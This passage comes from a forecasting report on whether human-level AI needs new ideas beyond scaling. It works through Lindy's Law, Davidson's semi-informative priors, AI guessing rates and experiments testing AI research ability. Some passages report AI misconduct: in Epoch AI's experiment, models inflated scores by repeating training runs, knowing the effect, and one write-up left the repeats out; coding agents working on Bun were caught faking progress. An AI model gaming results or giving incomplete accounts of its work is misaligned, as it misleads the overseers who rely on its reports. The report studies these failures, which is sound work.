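Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and features of its coding agent, Claude Code. Both belong to the December 2026 recipe, so the rewrite is evidence for the scaling scenario on this kind of work. It is weaker evidence about new software, because someone then has to decide what the program should do.

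*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports research on ordinary software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A simple model can reconcile the first two figures. Suppose AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged. If writing code used to take 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, release time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77 per cent of what it was, and a team can release 30 per cent more. Even if writing code took no time, the team could release only 56 per cent more.

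The remaining 64 per cent would include deciding what to build, testing it with users and getting colleagues to agree. Part of this reflects things AI can't yet do, and part reflects delays that a perfect AI would also face, such as a monthly release schedule. The study can't separate the two, so it is better evidence that AI doesn't yet do most of a software team's work than that human-level AI needs a new idea.

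### Guessing and controlling a robot

Leading models still state falsehoods when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with the share of questions on which a model guesses, out of those it could not answer correctly. Its reports from October and November 2026 give these rates:

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
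| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not specified | 4% |

The difference is large in practice. For example, two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first also guesses on half of the other 40, and all its guesses are wrong, 20 of its 80 answers are wrong. If the second guesses on 4 per cent of those 40, fewer than 2 of its about 62 answers are wrong.

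Models from the same autumn differ so much that closing this gap probably doesn't require a new idea. Whatever Google did to Argon is already a known technique, although a low rate of guessing is useful only if the model also answers many questions correctly and doesn't refuse ones it could have answered. Models most likely guess because of how developers score answers. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing raises a model's average score. Changing the scoring is easy, but getting a model to estimate whether its answers are right on unfamiliar subjects may be harder.

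In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis also let general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Clumsiness alone wouldn't rule out human-level AI as defined here, but poor planning or a poor grasp of physics would. The result counts against the strongest version of LeCun's view, that language models can't learn enough about the physical world, but the 39 failures are consistent with a weaker version.

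### Cheap checking and the two readings

Progress has been fastest where a developer can find out cheaply whether an answer is right:

| Work | What checks the answer | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker | Minutes or hours |
| Moving a program to a new language | The old program and its tests | Minutes or hours |
| Forecasting | The event | Weeks or months |
| Making a product people want | Customers | Months or years |

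AI systems benefit in two ways when answers are easy to check. In training, the checks supply the scores for reinforcement learning. In use, an agent can test its own answer, find the error and try again, as the agents working on Bun did with 16,000 compiler errors. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about successes that can be checked, since there is no comparable way to prove that a business plan is brilliant.

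A checker can confirm that a proof is valid even when the proof answers the wrong question. In November 2026 volunteers connected their AI agents to a website called Left to Solve, which soon listed 2,616 open problems as solved. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that some of the proofs were valid but answered the wrong question, because someone had mistranslated the problem into Lean. Outside mathematics, stating the right question is often most of the work.

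The pattern could mean that developers need only more training tasks to close the remaining gaps. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes on the Riemann proof, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Developers can also make more things testable by building simulated companies, paying experts to grade work or using one model to mark another's work. Forecasting fits this reading, because events eventually provide the answers and developers can train models on questions about past events. If this reading is right, scaling will close most of the gaps, and *s*, the probability that scaling alone will suffice, should go up.

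The pattern could also reflect a limit of reinforcement learning, which can't teach what nobody can score. Much valuable work gets only slow or disputed feedback. A chief executive makes a few big decisions in a decade and never finds out how the alternatives would have gone. People somehow learn from such experience, and if models can't, more training on easily scored tasks won't help. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes a related argument about science, that AI will do less well the further a field moves from deduction towards experiment. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens and failed to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

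That failure is weak evidence, since physicists have failed at the same problem for generations. Forecasting also fits Defector's scale badly, because it relies less on deduction than almost any other intellectual work. The figures on software releases fit the scale better.

The two readings make different predictions, and three kinds of evidence would help to separate them:

- **Transfer.** Developers could train copies of one model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 kinds of checkable task, and have experts grade all of them blind on work with no automatic score. If the grades keep rising, more tasks are enough. If they level off while the scores on checkable tasks still rise, the method has a limit.
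- **Catching up.** When developers build a good simulator for a neglected field, the first reading predicts quick improvement. The humanoid test is a convenient case, since a simulator can score any number of attempts. If success is still near 61 per cent after two years of serious training, the second reading gains.
- **Failures.** It would help to know which problems the models can't solve. If they mostly fail on long proofs, more compute should help. If they fail where a proof needs a concept nobody has defined, it may not. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not revealed which of its 4,000 problems defeated the model.

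Even strong evidence for the second reading wouldn't establish the new-research scenario, because someone may already have published a way to learn from slow and noisy feedback that would work if a developer tried it on a large model.

### Whether AI is already at human level

Some people think AGI already exists. In September 2026 OpenAI's Greg Brockman said of AGI, "I do think we're there." If he is right about human-level AI as defined here, the present recipe was enough and *s* is 100 per cent.

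The abilities of current systems support his view. The same family of systems can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, match professional forecasters and do a year of programming in 11 days. No person can do all of that. Many of the remaining failures also don't show that the systems fall short of human level. GPT-6 Astra can't solve 66 of the 68 Erdős problems, but neither can any living mathematician.

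But superhuman skill at mathematics can't make up for a missing ability, and released models still lack continual learning. The Bun agents needed an engineer to notice that they were faking progress. Hassabis, whose definition of AGI is stricter, also thinks it is still years away.

Brockman has a better case under OpenAI's economic definition, but the mathematics adds little to it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects that people who understood the ideas would find some. Better evidence would be firms handing whole jobs to AI and getting the same output. A 30 per cent rise in software releases is far short of that. Slow adoption could explain some of the shortfall, so the economic figures can't prove Brockman wrong either.

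### Results from secret recipes

Outsiders often cannot tell what produced a result. OpenAI has not released the model behind the October proofs. It published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of them, and the model's proof of the weaker Riemann result did not come from the standard procedure. The model's ability could come from a larger pretraining run, more reinforcement learning on proofs or a training method that nobody outside the company has heard of. Alpöge's models were also internal.

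Forecasters can count the proofs as evidence of what the December 2026 recipe can do without knowing how OpenAI got them, because the recipe includes secret methods already in use. How OpenAI got them matters much more for estimating how fast scaling alone will improve on that starting point. If OpenAI used ten times the compute, another tenfold increase may bring a similar jump. If the results came from an idea that one of its researchers had in the spring, then progress in 2026 still depended on new ideas, and the next jump may have to wait for another one.

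## How often new ideas have arrived in the past

If human-level AI needs a new idea, the dates of earlier ideas give a rough guide to how long it might take to arrive. Scott Alexander (2026) uses these dates in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* to answer people who think human-level AI must be far off because language models will never reach it. He grants that language models won't, and asks how long a replacement would take.

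Alexander lists six landmarks. He works out the waits for only two, deep learning and the transformer, but the same rule gives the other four.

| Landmark | Date | Age in 2026, and median wait for the next | 25 per cent chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | About 70 years | About 23 years |
| Multilayer perceptron (a network with intermediate layers) | 1967 | 59 years | 20 years |
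| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 years | 5 years |
| Transformer and large language models | 2017 | 9 years | 3 years |
| Training on human feedback, chatbots | 2022 | 4 years | 16 months |
| Written reasoning and inference compute | 2024 | 2 years | 8 months |

Alexander treats the list as a family tree. The further back human-level AI branches off from language models, the bigger the missing idea must be. Yann LeCun would keep deep learning but replace the language model, so the relevant landmark for him is the transformer. Someone who thinks deep learning was a mistake should use the landmark from 2010.

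### The Lindy estimate

The waits come from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it already has. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends it as the default for anyone who knows nothing else about a process. If a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, a walker can reasonably hope to see it erupt within the hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the hour would be an extraordinary coincidence.

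The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between two landmarks. Let the gap last *T* years, and let *u* be the fraction of it that has passed, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The last landmark is then *t* = *uT* years old, and the remaining wait is (1 − *u*)*T*, which equals *t*(1 − *u*)/*u*. This is longer than *s* years exactly when *u* is less than *t*/(*t* + *s*), so

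P(wait > *s*) = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

For the transformer, *t* is 9. The chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or one half. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, so the chance of an arrival within three years is 25 per cent. Alexander concludes that even people who want a new paradigm should give it a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three to five years, about as soon as optimists about language models expect human-level AI. The same formula gives a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than 81 years. Because the average wait is infinite, a forecaster should quote the median.

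The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, found a flaw in this derivation. The random-moment argument works only for someone who doesn't yet know how old the last landmark is. Someone who does know should start from their earlier beliefs about the lengths of such gaps, rule out lengths shorter than the landmark's age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. This gives *t*/(*t* + *s*) only if they had believed that the chance of a gap longer than *x* years is proportional to 1/*x*.

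Caves therefore recommends the rule only where a process has no identifiable time scale. His example of misuse is the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. The rule gave them a 10 per cent chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that every major-league team had an equal chance each year would have given them 26 per cent. They won in 2005. The gaps in Alexander's list range from two to 43 years, so AI research has no obvious time scale and the rule is more defensible here than in baseball.

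### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson developed a more careful version for the funder Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year they learn only how much research and computing has gone into AI and whether AGI has arrived. His definition of AGI is close to this report's definition of human-level AI, but it also requires that the AI cost no more than a person.

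He begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* failures, the next trial has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

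Davidson replaces the 50 per cent with a *first-trial probability*, 1/*N*, which expresses how hard the problem looked at the start. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Davidson calls *v* the number of virtual successes. It controls how quickly failures lower the estimated probability of success. If that probability starts at 1/100, 50 failures reduce it to 1/150 when *v* is 1 and only to 1/105 when *v* is 10. When *v* is 0.1, they reduce it to 1/600, which Davidson considers an overreaction. He prefers values from 0.5 to 1.

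To choose the first-trial probability, he looks at other ambitious projects. Eleven major goals that scientific fields reached took a median of 75 years, though counting only successes makes research look easier than it is. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any year. He chooses a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and calls all the arguments for it fairly weak.

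The forecaster must also decide what counts as a trial. It could be a calendar year, a 1 per cent increase in all the AI research done so far, or a 1 per cent increase in the compute of the largest training run. Research and compute have grown fast, so defining trials by either of them packs more chances of success into the coming years. Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were:

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
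|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The estimate depends most on the first-trial probability. With calendar years as trials, increasing that probability from 1/1,000 to 1/50 raises the estimate from 1.5 to 12 per cent. With the first-trial probability at its central value, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate only from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. Davidson averaged over many versions and arrived at 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18. That estimate would fall to 4.6 per cent if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

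These figures cover AGI by any route, so they bear on *a*, the probability that some method will suffice by a given date, rather than on the new-research scenario alone. By design, they exclude evidence about what AI systems can do, so they are a starting point for a forecast. Some of the inputs are also out of date. Davidson's central estimate assumed that the largest training run of 2036 would cost $1 billion, but leading systems already cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop in early 2026.

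Base rates can also suddenly stop being accurate. If each open conjecture has a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, we should expect about 0.3 solutions per 100 conjectures in six months. By djbinder's count, people and AI systems solved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned open problems in six months of 2026.

### A worked example

Davidson's rule also applies to Alexander's narrower question. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 gave an idea as big as the transformer a 1 in 20 chance of arriving each year, with *v* equal to 1. After nine years without one, the chance for the next year is 1/(20 + 9), or 1/29. If none arrives, the chance falls to 1/30 the year after, and then to 1/31. The chance that none arrives in all three years is 28/29 × 29/30 × 30/31 = 28/31. The chance that one arrives within three years is therefore about 10 per cent, compared with Alexander's 25 per cent.

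When *v* is 1, the chance of waiting more than *s* years is Lindy's formula with *N* − 1 years added to the landmark's age. Using Lindy's Law without this adjustment is equivalent to assuming that there was no reason in 2017 to expect a long wait. Davidson criticizes this assumption using the example of a new building. Someone who knows only that it has stood for a month should still expect it to stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings do.

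| Assumption in 2017 | Within three years | By the end of 2040 | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy's Law | 25% | 61% | 9 years |
| 1 in 7 a year | 17% | 48% | 15 years |
| 1 in 20 a year | 10% | 33% | 28 years |
| 1 in 50 a year | 5% | 19% | 58 years |

The 1 in 7 row is based on the gap between deep learning and the transformer on Alexander's list. A single gap is very little data, and the history doesn't rule out the rows below it.

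### Whether the next landmark is the right one

Alexander chose his landmarks with hindsight. His list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, although researchers developed backpropagation in that period, and it is still the standard way to work out how each weight should change during training. Adding backpropagation wouldn't affect his estimate, which depends only on the most recent landmark of the right size. But there is no agreed measure of size, and a forecaster who ranks reasoning models alongside the transformer gets a median wait of two years instead of Alexander's nine.

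Jumps in test scores can be counted without relying on anyone's list of important ideas. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* fitted a model to successive records on machine-learning benchmarks and estimated that about one improvement in 50 is more than ten times as large as recent ones. On a benchmark with ten new records a year, that would mean about one such jump every five years. However, a jump can occur without a new paradigm, and an important idea may produce only a small gain at first.

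The next landmark idea may already have been published, because ideas often look unimportant at first. In 2018, few people would have considered the transformer as important as deep learning. If researchers published the next landmark in 2023, the nine-year count is wrong, and under the freeze-date rule that idea is a known technique. Alexander's estimate therefore covers part of the known-technique scenario as well as the new-research scenario.

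The next major idea might also not be what human-level AI needs. Under Lindy's Law, there is a 61 per cent chance of an idea as important as the transformer by the end of 2040. If one in three such ideas would be enough for human-level AI, the chance that the first arrives by then and is enough is only about 20 per cent. If human-level AI instead needs two particular ideas, each with an independent 61 per cent chance of arriving by then, the chance of getting both is 37 per cent.

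Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These raised his estimate slightly, from 4.2 to 5.4 per cent for two achievements. He had kept the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed and made no assumption about how many achievements remained. People who can name two achievements that are still missing have information his model leaves out, so their estimate should be lower.

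### Harder ideas and more researchers

Researchers may have found the easy ideas first, in which case later ones would take longer to find. Alexander replies that fields also recruit more people over time, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The field of AI has grown unusually fast, so he expects the next paradigm to come sooner than Lindy's Law predicts.

Bloom and colleagues provide the best-known evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and they found the same pattern in many other industries. This fits the first half of Alexander's reply, since chips kept improving at the old rate only because the number of researchers grew so much.

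Machine learning seems to have followed the same pattern. In a 2020 study described in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Tamay Besiroglu compared the number of people publishing in several areas of machine learning with progress on standard benchmarks, including 56 measures for computer vision. The number of researchers rose, but progress did not visibly speed up. This supports a constant rate of advance rather than the faster one Alexander expects.

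Economists disagree about what such figures mean. An OECD book gives the example of crop yields that rise by the same absolute amount each year with constant research effort. The percentage gain shrinks each year, which Bloom and colleagues would count as ideas getting harder to find, but others would say that the same effort still produces the same gain. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms now get more patents from each unit of research spending, although their growth has weakened for other reasons. But firms patent thousands of minor improvements, so patents are a poor guide to how often major ideas like the transformer appear.

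*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* cites larger teams and longer reference lists as signs that AI researchers have to master more existing work before they can add to it. The field has grown quickly enough to offset a good deal of this. According to *Position* (2024), a paper that urges researchers to publish their negative results, the number of AI papers doubled about every 23 months and passed 4,000 a month in 2023. That is growth of 44 per cent a year, whereas Davidson's central estimate assumed that research effort would grow by 11 per cent. But a lot of the effort behind these papers is duplicated, because researchers seldom publish failures and others try the same things again.

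In a simple model, how often new paradigms arrive depends heavily on continued growth in research. Suppose each paradigm takes twice as much research as the last, and the amount of research done each year doubles every seven years. New paradigms then arrive every seven years. If the field stops growing just after one arrives, the next takes about 10 years and the one after that about 20. The number of human researchers can't keep growing by 44 per cent a year for long, so beyond the early 2030s the pace may depend on whether AI systems can do the research.

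### From idea to full-scale system

It takes time to turn an idea into a working system. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that the computers will already exist when the next paradigm arrives. He is right about the hardware. Davidson estimated that a human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, and the largest training runs now probably use about a thousand times that. If someone found a method that learned as efficiently as a brain, they could run it on existing machines.

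Reasoning models are a useful precedent because developers already had the hardware for them. Researchers had published the ingredients by 2022, and OpenAI released o1 about two years later. But o1 extended an existing kind of model, and replacing the transformer would probably require rebuilding more of the system.

People argued about this delay in the comments on Yarrow Bouchard's forum post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (October 2025). A commenter called titotal pointed out that today's tools are tuned to today's methods, so a different approach would run into new bottlenecks. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered that much of the software is general enough to carry over. Bouchard compared the delay to the four decades between backpropagation and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous. Researchers spent much of that time waiting for faster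 computers, so the comparison probably exaggerates the delay for a new idea today.

LeCun's forecast for his own design is harder to dismiss. He published the design in 2022 and said in 2024 that reaching human level would take at least another decade and probably much more. That is at least 12 years from publication to human level, even though he believes in the idea and has access to plenty of hardware. Inventors can also be too pessimistic, though. Byrnes mentions that Wilbur Wright once guessed powered flight was 50 years away, then flew two years later.

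The estimate depends heavily on the delay between a new idea and the human-level AI it produces. With a two-year delay, the idea must arrive by the end of 2038 to produce human-level AI by the end of 2040, and the chance of that under Lindy's Law is 57 per cent. The chance falls to 50 per cent with a five-year delay and to 18 per cent with LeCun's 12 years.

### Proposals already on the shelf

Alexander thinks a stall in scaling would hardly interrupt progress. In his view, laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have, after which progress would resume at the old rate.

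A proposal that a laboratory could try within months is a known technique under the freeze-date rule. Alexander is therefore predicting that if scaling fails, known techniques will probably work instead. This prediction is about the gap between *s* and *k*, and does not help if nobody has had the right idea yet.

Researchers have proposed many new approaches. LeCun's company is developing one, and DeepMind already pursues speculative ideas alongside scaling. OpenAI added reasoning training while it was still enlarging its pretraining runs, so laboratories don't always wait for progress to stall before changing their methods.

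But a few months seems too short. Small experiments can miss a method whose advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's did, so a laboratory would have to test each serious proposal at several sizes. When a test failed, researchers often wouldn't know whether the problem was the idea or how they had set it up. Returns to scaling may also fade gradually, and laboratories would then disagree about whether there was a stall. One or two years is a more plausible guess, but only if one of the proposals works.

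Alexander's essay on sigmoids gives an example of both outcomes. Aircraft speed records kept rising for decades as engineers moved from propellers to turbojets and then to newer engines. The records stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. AI developers have a much stronger financial motive to continue, but that doesn't guarantee that a successor exists or that it will improve at the old rate.

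### A chance below 0.1 per cent by 2032

Bouchard is far more sceptical than Alexander and puts the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1 per cent. Bouchard (2025) repeated the figure a month later in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*. The definition of AGI is strict and requires a system to match people in learning from few examples, reliability, adaptability and creativity.

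The October post gives several reasons for thinking that language models won't reach AGI. Benchmarks mainly cover tasks that software can grade, AI had done little for productivity, agents performed badly on real tasks, and the returns to scaling were shrinking. AGI would then require another paradigm. Nobody knows what it would be, and Bouchard considers it extremely unlikely that a new paradigm could go from conception to AGI in seven years.

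Byrnes also doubts that language models will reach AGI, and objects only to the confidence. He asks readers to imagine being told in 2018 that an approach found in one or two obscure papers would, within seven years, attract hundreds of billions of dollars and solve olympiad maths problems. They would have thought this extremely unlikely, but it happened. He would start at about a 50 per cent chance that a new approach goes from obscurity to AGI within seven years, and says he wouldn't have bothered to reply to an estimate below 20 per cent.

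Bouchard answered that language models had already had seven years and still weren't AGI, so the example doesn't show that seven years is enough. The 0.1 per cent was also an estimate for AGI by any route, and Bouchard had given no number for this one step. Byrnes then accepted that an approach usually needs far more than seven years from its *first* obscure paper. But he said the approach that eventually succeeds may already have been in development for decades, and could need little more time once it starts to look impressive.

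Bouchard is right about the example, but if all routes together have at most a 0.1 per cent chance, so does each route. In October 2025 the transformer was eight years old, so Lindy's Law gave a 27 per cent chance of a comparable idea within three years. The chance that this idea was the right one and led to AGI in the remaining four years would have to be below 0.4 per cent to keep the total below 0.1 per cent. Davidson's method gives a similar result. With calendar years as trials and *v* equal to 1, a 0.1 per cent chance between 2026 and 2032 requires a first-trial probability of about 1 in 7,000. Someone who believed that in 1956 would have expected AGI to take around 7,000 years.

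The history of ideas can't justify such a low figure, so the support has to come from evidence about current systems. Some of that evidence is already out of date. Bouchard wrote that language models had never produced a new scientific discovery or theoretical insight, but 13 months later Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude models. Models still need far more examples than people do, but a forecaster can infer little from this gap about how long researchers will take to close it.

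## Whether AI can find the missing ideas itself

People came up with every landmark on Alexander's list. If AI systems can take over some of this work, a missing idea could arrive much sooner than the history suggests. The new-research scenario would then depend on how far the other two routes get, because scaling and known techniques might produce systems that fall short of human level but are good enough at machine learning research to find the missing ideas.

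Suppose a forecaster gives known techniques a 50 per cent chance of sufficing by 2040 and, if they don't suffice, gives people a 20 per cent chance of finding the missing idea and building the system in time. The new-research case then gets 10 per cent. Now suppose that present methods, if they fall short, still have a 50 per cent chance of producing good AI researchers, who would raise the 20 per cent to 60. The chance of finding the idea and building the system in time then averages 40 per cent, so the new-research case doubles to 20 per cent and *a* rises from 60 to 70 per cent.

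If scaling and known techniques stopped working in 2028, developers would have neither human-level AI nor AI systems that could help them find another way. Evidence of such a stall should therefore lower *a* by more than it would if people did all the research.

Under the freeze-date rule, an idea that an AI system first describes in 2029 counts as new research. Someone who favors scaling could fairly argue that scaling produced the system that found the idea, but this affects only which route the idea is classified under and doesn't change when human-level AI arrives.

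AI systems doing research would be least reliable if what they lack is the ability to form important new concepts, because they would need that ability to find the remedy. They are more likely to solve a problem like continual learning, because a system can design and run experiments on forgetting even if it can't keep learning for months itself.

### Two tests of original research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a self-distillation method. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained with SDPO did well early on but later lost much of what they had learned. The first two models in Epoch AI's experiment had not been trained on the SDPO paper.

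On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. Its method slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from lucky ones. Their transcripts show they knew the repeats would have this effect. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's barely mentioned them. Someone would have to check all such work, which would use up part of the time AI saves.

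The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included descriptions of SDPO, but neither model matched it. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but stopped after several bad results without identifying that the fault was in its setup rather than in the idea.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less defined task. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the result like a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs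 and web access.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote two complete papers. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The paper describes the agents' first ideas as reasonable and similar to its authors' own early approaches, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of this kind could work, with about 110 hours left. An AI reviewer turned down every draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Researchers who worked like this would probably have dropped the transformer, because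 its advantage was tiny in small models.

It is not clear that more compute would have helped, since both agents left over half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, the agent spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. It used real data, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial examples, but it too contributed nothing new.

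Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team is also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Fable 5's score in the other experiment may be too low as well, because Anthropic deliberately limited its AI research abilities. But the two experiments used different tasks and graders, and neither produced an original method that worked. The newest public models still seem to fall short of a research employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for staff.

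Kirgis and colleagues also found a possible way to improve models' research judgement. The AI reviewer identified many of the faults the human graders later considered decisive, although it gave them no more weight than minor ones. If models can judge research better than they can do it, developers could use those judgements as scores in reinforcement learning. But all the drafts were poor, so nobody knows whether the reviewer would recognise a good one.

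### A doubling at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic points the other way. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR spent mid-August to late October 2026 studying the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

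The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought AI was causing most of the current acceleration, the claim Tadepalli disputes, but that other causes had mattered a great deal in late 2025.

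The kind of help AI gives matters more for the new-research scenario than the amount. Anthropic told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR's view in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, but that development could accelerate further. METR's assessment is more current than either experiment because METR had data on unreleased models.

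Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes a dramatic speed-up or only expects one. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen current models do. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR had already interpreted METR's report as showing that Anthropic had met the threshold. Anthropic's statement deserves some weight because it invites more scrutiny of the company, but it is a forecast about speed and doesn't establish that AI can produce the missing ideas.

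Other developers describe a similar position. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which Turing Post describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

### Faster engineering and new ideas

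Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) separates engineering (writing code, setting up computers and overseeing training) from research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). Anthropic reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much worse at choosing goals. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test had the same strengths and weaknesses.

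Speeding up coding doesn't speed up research in proportion. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. By autumn, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

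Productivity can rise twelvefold while the overall pace only doubles if AI speeds up only part of the work, as with software releases. If that part used to take 55 per cent of the time, doing it 12 times as fast would double the overall pace, and doing it instantly would raise the pace only 2.2 times. Further gains would have to come from the other 45 per cent, which would include waiting for training runs and deciding what to try. The staff may also have overestimated, and METR found their answers hard to interpret.

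The doubling's effect on a forecast depends on whether it extends to ideas. Lindy's Law gave a 61 per cent chance of an idea as important as the transformer by the end of 2040. If AI doubled the rate at which such ideas arrive, the 14 years to then would count as 28 and the chance would rise to 76 per cent. For someone who in 2017 put the chance of such an idea at 1 in 20 a year, it would rise from 33 to 50 per cent. If AI speeds up only the engineering, the original figures are more accurate.

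Faster engineering would still greatly help the known-technique scenario, because researchers could test published methods at several model sizes and try many more combinations without needing new ideas. A forecaster who accepts METR's estimate should therefore be more confident in raising *k* than in raising the gap between *k* and *a*.

The mathematical results are the best evidence that AI can supply ideas too. Some of the proofs needed steps that experts hadn't thought of, so models can do more than carry out instructions. But people had stated the problems, and a computer could check the answers within hours. The models didn't have to choose a problem or decide to persist with an unpromising approach for months, and the agents failed at both in AI research.

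The same approach might work for some missing ideas. Developers can score continual learning, for example, by training a model on several skills in turn and measuring how much of each it keeps. They could then set thousands of agents to work on improving that score. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI agents have already beaten experts at some AI research tasks with fixed targets, including faster training of models the size of GPT-2. But agents would have to run most of their tests on small models, and a method that wins there may fail in a large one, whereas a valid proof holds at any scale.

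### Whether self-improvement can sustain itself

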